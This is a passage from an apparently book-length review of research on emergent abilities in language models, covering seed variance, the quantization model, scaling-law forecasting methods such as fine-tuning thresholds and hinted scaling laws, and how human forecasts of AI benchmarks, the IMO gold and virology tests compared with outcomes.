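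*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence because it identifies a cause. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a string or continuing a numbered list. In each successful run, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between two saved copies. The timing of the jump varied by seed, but larger models tended to improve earlier and succeed more often. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million solved the string-repetition task, but some smaller models never did.

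The researchers then took the copy of the model saved just before a jump and replaced the attention patterns in 16 of its heads with those from the copy saved just after. This change alone recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right tokens.

A simpler experiment suggests why this part is hard to learn gradually. The researchers trained a model to predict bits, each of which depended on a fixed set of 3 out of 16 earlier bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped each time the model found one of the sets. When they biased the attention towards the right bits, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16, and attending to the wrong ones gives the model little information about which ones are right. If each answer depends on 16 bits out of 32,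 there are about 600 million possibilities, and the models made almost no progress on such problems.

The "abrupt" changes in the Pythia experiments could have been gradual over shorter intervals, because the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The probability also jumped at different times for different examples of the same task, so an average over many examples would rise more smoothly.

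In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), small models trained to solve algebra puzzles learned to copy facts quite suddenly, but the later skills that built on copying developed gradually. The stages came in the same order with every random seed. Someone who had seen a few of these runs could have predicted which skill would come next, though not exactly when.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

As Ganguli and colleagues had noted, an abrupt change on one task barely affects the overall loss. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory that also accounts for the power law in the loss. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given skill or not. In their theory, models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow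 a power law, so a few skills are useful all the time and most very rarely.

For example, suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill, and the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k². The loss on a prediction is 5 if the model lacks the skill and 1 if it has it.

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.024 |
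| 1,000 | 0.061% | 1.0024 |

The loss can't go below 1, and each tenfold increase in the number of skills removes about nine-tenths of the loss above 1. This is a power law, like those researchers fit to real models. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same law as the model grows. When the model learns the 100th skill, the loss on the predictions that need it drops from 5 to 1. Only 0.006% of all predictions need that skill, so the average loss falls by about 0.0002, which is too little to notice on a graph.

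Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. As they increased the size of the network or the amount of data, the total loss fell smoothly, but the network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. This shows that a smooth loss curve is not evidence against a network learning individual skills suddenly.

Real language fits the theory less well. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions depend on many skills at once. They admit that it might be simpler to assume that learning is gradual at every level, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one model of each size.

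Later theoretical work supports parts of the quantization model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with the number of training steps.

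The theory implies that anyone who could estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training text could also estimate when a model would learn it. Models would learn rare skills late, but would learn them sooner if a developer added more text on the subject. However, no one has a reliable way to count how often a skill such as planning a computer intrusion would be useful across trillions of tokens.

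Another approach is to describe the jumps without explaining them. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues fitted curves made of several power laws joined by smooth bends. With one bend, the formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the scale, y is the error and d is the scale at which the curve bends. Well below d the last factor is close to 1, and well above it the curve follows a different slope. The value of f determines how sharp the bend is. If c₁ and f are both 1, the last factor has already lowered the curve by a third at half the scale of the bend, which a forecaster could easily detect. If f is 0.1 instead, the reduction at that point is only 0.01%, far too small to find in noisy data. The formula may therefore fit a sharp jump very well afterwards without being any help in predicting it.

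### In-context learning as an explanation

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues questioned whether the reported abilities were emergent at all. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on models of up to 175 billion parameters. They pointed out that testers usually put solved examples in the prompt or use models further trained to follow instructions, and they regard this training as a hidden form of the same help. Without either, most of the supposed emergent abilities disappeared. They concluded that in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language could together account for the abilities.

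The first version of the paper, in 2023, reported no evidence that reasoning had emerged and presented this as a reason to be less worried about safety. When the final version came out, Iryna Gurevych, the senior author, said there was no evidence that the complex thinking behind some of the feared threats had emerged, but that this did not mean AI posed no threat at all.

The experiments are useful because they separate what a model can do alone from what it can do with examples. But explaining an ability doesn't let us predict when it will appear. If in-context learning lies behind many abilities, forecasting them requires predicting how well the next model will learn from its context and which tasks that will let it do. The induction-head formula predicts when a simple copying mechanism forms early in training, but it can't be used to predict when a model will be able to use three solved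 examples to do a new kind of task.

The distinction also matters less for misuse than for theory. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can put examples in the prompt, and the harm is the same whether the model is reasoning or following a pattern. The study covered models from before developers began extensive training in written reasoning, so its finding about reasoning doesn't carry over to later systems.

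In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that disputes about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss the point, because the abilities arise from the joint behaviour of a complex system that is very sensitive to its starting conditions. He cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as a completely new random start. This is consistent with the differences between seeds, but it doesn't make everything about a model unpredictable. In the Qwen experiments, the ordinary training losses for the 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster, even though the MMLU results for the same seeds split into two groups.

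### From small models to the largest ones

Hardly any of the evidence on random seeds comes from models near the frontier, mainly because of cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes experiments at only 3 billion parameters, yet the researchers could afford just one run for most settings and three for the most important one. Those three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a group of benchmarks, but on a test of grammar, the effect of the training method being studied ranged from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. Results on particular skills can vary more than the average does, and three runs are too few to reveal two clusters of results if one of them is rare.

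The skills are also very simple. Copying a string may depend on one or two attention patterns, whereas attacking a company network takes many skills. Baherwani and colleagues call it an open question whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

Larger models succeeded more consistently in the experiments, so chance probably matters little when the largest models learn the tasks in these studies. But even the largest model is small relative to the hardest tasks it might learn, and its success on those could still depend on the random seed. A developer who trains such a model only once can't tell whether another run would have turned out differently.

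Most of the sudden changes in these experiments happened during training, so a developer can look for them by testing saved copies of the model as a run proceeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that an ability may appear after only a little more training, so finding nothing in an earlier copy offers limited assurance about the finished model. It also notes that a model's internal workings and its behaviour can change at different times. When the internal change comes first, as it did in the modular addition network, a developer who knew what to look for would have time to act before the ability showed up in any test.

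## Tests of whether task performance can be predicted in advance

Induction heads form abruptly, yet a formula predicts when they will form. To test whether benchmark scores are also predictable, researchers forecast a large model's score from smaller models and check the result. The cleanest test records the forecast before anyone has trained the large model. Such tests are rare, so most studies use a backtest, in which researchers take a family of finished models, withhold the largest models' scores from the forecasting method, and compare its predictions with those scores. A backtest can show that a method works, but the researchers already know that the ability appeared, which may influence their choice of method.

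### GPT-4's coding score and a reversed trend

The best-known forecast made in advance is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. It predicted a continuous metric, the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of a model's attempts that produce a working program). OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, fitted a power law to those models' results, and extrapolated it to GPT-4. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to show, although GPT-4 used about a thousand times as much compute as the models in the fit.

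OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It described its predictions as very accurate for problems where it could estimate several smaller models' pass rates. A small model that fails every attempt has a measured pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm, so there is no trend to extend. The forecast therefore covered skills that small models already had to some degree, which are not emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' sense. Its success is only weak evidence about abilities that small models seem to lack.

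The same report has an example of a misleading trend. In a task called hindsight neglect, the model must say whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100, and loses. The bet was still a good one. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, every solved example in the prompt shows a good bet that won or a bad bet that lost, so a model may learn to judge by the outcome. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, had included it because it showed that pattern. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier models would have wrongly forecast an even lower score.

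### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The team consisted of the three researchers who had proposed the metric explanation and six colleagues. For each question, they followed the calculation that turns a model's raw prediction into a score.

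1. The model gives the right option a log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of its probability among everything the model might write next.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself.
3. The tester ignores everything except the options on offer, and divides the right option's probability by the total for all of them. This gives the right option's share.
4. The model scores 1 if the right option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

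At each step, the researchers measured how closely the result followed training compute across a model family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-likelihood had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Undoing the logarithm doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlation stayed the same. Once the calculation took the wrong options into account, the figure fell from 90% to about 40%. Turning the shares into accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

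Here is an invented question with four options and three models of increasing size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the right option | −3.9 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Probability of the right option | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 8%, 1%, 1% | 5%, 3%, 2% |
| Right option's share | 50% | 38% | 67% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
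| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The right option becomes more probable with each increase in model size, and a forecaster could extend that trend. But the medium-sized model also gives much more probability to one of the wrong options, so its score falls. To predict the score, the forecaster would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

The Brier score does not solve this problem, because it depends on the same shares, and in the real data it did no better than they did. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score to remove jumps from LaMDA's results. The two findings are compatible, because a metric can turn a jump into a smooth curve without making the curve easy to extrapolate. The metric explanation is therefore still an argument that abilities don't appear suddenly, but the later paper shows that, for multiple-choice tests, it doesn't settle whether anyone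 could have predicted the scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability that a model gives to every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of the right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but models that give the right option the same probability can differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they give the wrong ones. The researchers left open whether such forecasts would work. They measured correlations rather than forecasting errors, so the 40% figure is not a success rate.

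Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts on tasks where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. They backtested forecasts of the largest Pythia model's performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Forecasts based on compute were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. They also tried a formula based on the probability that a model gives to a worked solution. Its fitted constants were stable even when they came from models with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall, and using it for a model that doesn't exist yet would require first predicting the probability that model will give to the solution.

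The researchers also counted a problem as solved if any of up to 10,000 attempts succeeded, which raises weak models' scores above zero. This did not extend the range of the compute-based forecasts. With 10,000 attempts, the forecasts needed models within a factor of about 30 of the target model's compute.

### Tasks without a reliable trend

All of these methods assume that task performance follows a trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues checked this assumption with data from two earlier studies. Usually, a task had no predictable scaling law, even when they kept the training data and the text for measuring loss the same. Some scores rose and fell, some followed no trend, and others jumped. The share of tasks that scaled reliably was as low as 39%. A trend in one experimental set-up also did not guarantee a similar trend in another,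 so a developer can't safely use a formula from someone else's models.

The researchers limited their conclusion to current practice, and Lourie's later work with Cho and colleagues, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), suggests that part of the problem lies in how people train small models. The paper studied hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. Bad settings do more damage to small models than to larger ones. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best possible loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million.

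Trying too few combinations of training settings can hide a real scaling law. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations at each size, they could not see any law in the losses of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of larger models. The largest model had only 268 million parameters, and the researchers warn that small errors grow as a forecaster extrapolates further. They predicted only loss, but they think the tuning problem is worse for forecasts of task scores, because a finished model goes through several stages of training. If so, badly tuned small models may explain some of the erratic trends from 2025, though nobody has yet shown how many.

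### Forecasting a jump before it happens

A score that stays at the level of guessing gives a forecaster the least information. To learn more from models with such scores, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained them further on examples of the task. The score then began to rise at a higher loss, which a weaker model can reach. Training on more examples moved this threshold to a still higher loss.

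They described the score by

score = B + A · max(E − loss, 0)

where B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. For a model fine-tuned on D examples, they found that E was close to

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are constants fitted to the data. Setting D to the handful of solved examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a forecast for models with no fine-tuning.

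Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, and used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find the true thresholds. The forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. They then removed the later copies to see how early the method would have worked.

| Benchmark | Task | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
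| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

This forecasts a jump in performance using only models from before the jump, but over a short range of compute. In the early model families, the largest model used between 5 and 66 times as much compute as the next largest, so every gap was wider than the method's longest successful forecast. Snell and colleagues contrast their range with the thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast, which had the advantage of starting from models that could already solve some of the problems.

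They also made one forecast that they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in a hard benchmark called APPS. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept using the same training data. Meta's later models were trained on different data, so they can't be used to test the forecast. The forecast also shows that the test of success was loose. A gap of 0.15 in loss corresponded to a model more than four times as large, so at that scale an error of 0.1 would put the predicted size off by a factor of nearly three.

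For misuse, the threshold after fine-tuning may matter more than the one the method is designed to predict. Someone with a few hundred good examples and access to a model's parameters may be able to use fine-tuning to produce the ability in a model that fails the ordinary test.

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) based their predictions on the opposite trends in performance on easy and hard questions, which can cancel out and leave the average flat. One of their hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right answer a probability of 18%, and gave 29% to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't". Somewhat better models may make this mistake more often, before still better ones learn to account for the negation.

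Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged the two, and converted the result into accuracy. They used only models below the threshold where accuracy starts to jump, and their method predicted the later rise better than a single S-shaped curve on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. But they chose each threshold by eye, from a graph that already showed the jump. They also chose the shapes of their curves after seeing that easy and hard questions behave differently. A forecaster who had only the flat part of the graph would not know where the threshold was or which shapes to expect, so the test overstates how well the method would have worked in advance.

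They pointed out that many rival methods have a bigger advantage, because their fits include models that are already past the jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models to avoid the cost of training new ones. It assumes that model families differ mainly in efficiency, so results from all of them can go into one formula. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed a smooth S-shaped curve that was predictable from smaller models. The formula also accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks. That is useful when agent tests are expensive, but for a model that nobody has trained, a forecaster must first predict the simpler scores.

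### Predicting later models and later stages of training

By 2026, researchers had far more public models and saved training runs to learn from. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute would not exceed. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models from the next few months that scored at or below this limit stayed within two percentage points of 98%. Even a two-point error can double the share of models that beat the limit, from the intended 2% to 4%.

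The test also covered only amounts of compute already in the earlier data. It shows whether the limit still holds under new training methods, which matters to a regulator who wants to know what performance is possible with today's compute, but not what happens with more compute. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a limit that ignored compute.

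Such a limit can quickly go out of date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on a set of hard competition mathematics problems rose from 3% in 2022 to 94% in 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52% over the same period. A forecast of the size at which models would learn competition mathematics, based on the training methods of 2022, would have been badly wrong about when small models could do it.

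In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict task scores without assuming that they follow a particular curve. They used records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network receives a model's scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities that the model gives to individual words of a test text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true future loss.

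The network also gave a range for each prediction, and these ranges were meant to contain 80% of the true scores. They contained 77.6%, so they were only slightly too narrow. Such ranges could help a safety team, since a wide range is a reason to test more often.

However, the average error is small partly because many of the scores hardly changed. On MMLU, a forecaster who always gave the average score from the earlier runs would have been off by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the neural network. The researchers didn't report separately on tasks where scores stayed at chance level and then jumped. About 90% of the improvement over the usual formula came from using a neural network that takes earlier scores as input, and those scores contain little information while a model is still guessing.

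A model can sometimes follow a solution that it could not have produced. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* to get an earlier signal of benchmark performance. They gave a model the text of an expert solution and measured how well it predicted each token, for example how often the right token was among its five most likely. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 candidate metrics. For each benchmark, they picked one metric by fitting it to early copies of the model and checking it on slightly later ones.

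They then used the first 80,000 steps of one model's training to forecast its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. Forecasts from the new metrics were typically off by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, the new metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On one of the others, OpenBookQA, their forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact.

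All of these forecasts concern one model with 7 billion parameters and fairly easy multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues did not forecast scores on harder reasoning tests, though they showed that the metrics for those tests followed smooth curves during training. Both this method and the neural network track a single training run in progress, so a developer could use them to decide when to stop and test a model. They are less useful for deciding whether to begin a run many times larger than the last.

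### Giving small models part of the answer

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) reports the longest-range forecast so far of a jump in performance. It made each benchmark gradually easier until even weak models could score above zero. One method puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, much as it did with compute.

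This makes it possible to measure help in units of compute. In the following invented example, the forecaster has only two small models.

| Share of the solution shown | Model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP | Model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| A quarter | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Half | 1.6% | 7% |
| Three-quarters | 7% | 25% |
| All | 25% | 60% |

Giving the model another quarter of the solution raises accuracy about as much as using ten times the compute. If that pattern holds, giving it three-quarters of the solution has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in compute. The larger model gets 25% with that much help, so a model trained with 10²³ FLOP should get about 25% with none. Someone who looked only at the top row would see two scores near zero, which they might not be able to distinguish from noise.

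Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a formula with this structure:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F is the floor score before the ability appears, and L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ converts help into an equivalent increase in compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a large model without help.

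They tested this on Delphi, a family of models trained by the same recipe with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, the models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP, and the largest got 25.9%. The new formula predicted that score to within 3 percentage points using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP to the standard fit only reduced the error to 12 points.

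Wei and colleagues inferred that emergent abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. In this case, extrapolating the ordinary score failed, but the researchers made a good forecast from small models by changing the test. The forecast also gives the share of problems that a model solves without help, which is what people care about, rather than a Brier score or a count of correct tokens.

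The method also worked on families of finished models from Alibaba and Google, tested on the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Across all the families and benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, a standard curve fitted to two small models predicted that a model with 32 billion parameters would get nearly every AIME problem right. The model got 12% right, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

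These are still backtests, and the researchers made the task easier by leaving out of their main results any combination of model family and benchmark in which every model scored zero. The ability eventually appeared in all the remaining cases, so the headline errors don't measure how often the method would predict an ability that doesn't appear.

The thousandfold result also relied on a different kind of help, because weak models couldn't make much use of written hints. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% even when they were given the whole solution. For this forecast, the researchers therefore gave the solution to a stronger model and let it influence each token that the weak model wrote. That was easy for school mathematics. For a task that no existing model can do, a helper model with the solution might still work, but nobody has tested this.

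Chance differences between training runs also affected the accuracy of the forecasts. The researchers trained extra copies of the smaller Delphi models with different random seeds and averaged the results. In forecasts made from nine sets of smaller models, the mean error was 3.3 points with these averages and 10.2 points with the original single runs. A developer who trains only one small model of each size would get much less accurate forecasts from the same method.

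### Forecasts for abilities without a test

Every method here requires an existing test. Fine-tuning needs training examples, and hints and expert solutions need correct answers with the steps shown. Hu and colleagues came closest to forecasting an unfamiliar ability. Their network predicted scores for 13 tasks left out of its training about as accurately as for the other tasks. But it needed a model's early scores on those 13 tasks, so someone had to have identified the tasks and tested the model on them.

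Even when a dangerous task is known in advance, testers may lack the worked solution needed for a forecast. A full solution for making a biological weapon would be dangerous to write down. Computer intrusion is more practical, because testers can build a simulated network and record a successful attack. van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of such a record and letting the model finish the attack, which would turn a test that every small model fails into a series of easier ones. They haven't tried this, and they estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated attacks costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so a reliable forecast based on many attempts would be expensive.

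A good forecast of loss would not be enough to predict task performance. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data, but we can't tell from the loss alone what those capabilities are.

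## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Formulas fitted to small models can predict some benchmark scores, but most expectations about AI come from human judgement and from trend lines that combine many developers' models. Several forecasters have recorded probabilities or dates that we can now check. A forecast may prove too low because the ability jumped in a way that no trend known at the time would have predicted, or because the forecasters underrated an ability that followed its trend. One way to tell is to extend the trend as it stood on the day of the forecast and see whether the result is closer to what happened.

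### Benchmark scores from 2021 onwards

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on it.

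| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU were outside the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% probability. The forecasters had not expected the MATH score to pass 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt. Progress was slower than forecast only on the altered images, which test a system's resistance to attack.

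In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) credits a single model, Google's Minerva, with raising the best score on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50%. Google published Minerva on the day of the forecast deadline. If it had published a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been 7%, and the forecast would have been too high instead of too low. Nobody could have predicted 50% by extending the earlier scores. However, this jump doesn't show that the ability jumps with scale, because Minerva was also trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text.

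Forecasters of scores on the MMLU benchmark underrated progress that was already visible. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored far above the range the forecasters thought likely.

Steinhardt also registered his own forecasts that month, by estimating how much each likely improvement, such as larger models or better prompts, would add to the scores. In June 2023 the MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast (at the 41st percentile), and the MMLU score was slightly above it (at the 66th). The public forecasts on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. These results show that careful forecasters could sometimes predict scores on a familiar test a year ahead, though two benchmarks are a small sample.

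The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On MATH, MMLU and a reading comprehension test, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 21% to 44% chance, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%.

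The same people overestimated green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million, so general caution about technology can't explain their errors on AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. However, that result covers all 38 questions, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which a simple algorithm predicts well.

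### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and experts put it at 8.6%.

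In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the International Math Olympiad, as did Google. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model took the exam under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. OpenAI had not built the model specially for mathematics.

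Everyone in this group had thought the event unlikely, but one unlikely event is weak evidence about who forecasts well. Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky's judgement by two to one at most. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, which is hardly a change. Christiano thought that even these shifts might be too large, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question for long.

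Christiano also wrote that there was "~no trend to extrapolate" in 2021, so we can't tell from the gold medal whether forecasters had underestimated a trend. He did expect a gold to change his mind about how AI develops, and said it might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid transition to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%.

In July 2024 an AI system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which gave anyone who revisited the question a year's warning of the gold-medal result. A single forecast made four years ahead is a stricter test of foreseeability than a safety team needs to pass, if the team updates its forecasts.

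### Virologists and beginners

The forecast most directly relevant to dangerous capabilities concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failed laboratory experiments. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that their median answer was after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

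The experts had considered the test important. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this standard. They were wrong by at least five years about when AI would reach it.

This error is weak evidence of a jump, because the event was so close that the respondents had probably misjudged the models of the day. Testing those models during the survey could have corrected much of the error. The case was closer to an unlisted ability than to a sudden one. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that worked with the institute on the test, later found that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken it.

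By contrast, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 beginners had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to AI and the internet would finish all three, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% (about four people) and 6.6% (about five). The virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group.

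People underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. For assessing the risk of biological weapons, the date a model passes the written test is a poor substitute for a forecast of practical help.

Most of the predictions about 2025 evaluated in *2025 in AI predictions* also overestimated AI, although people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. An Open Philanthropy review of Metaculus forecasts cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias toward overestimation. The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI comes mainly from test scores.

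### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Anyone who wants a longer trend than a single benchmark provides can use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR has human experts attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

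Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model takes to do them.

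In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace then seemed to increase. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, but saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded training. He had seen fairly good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks.

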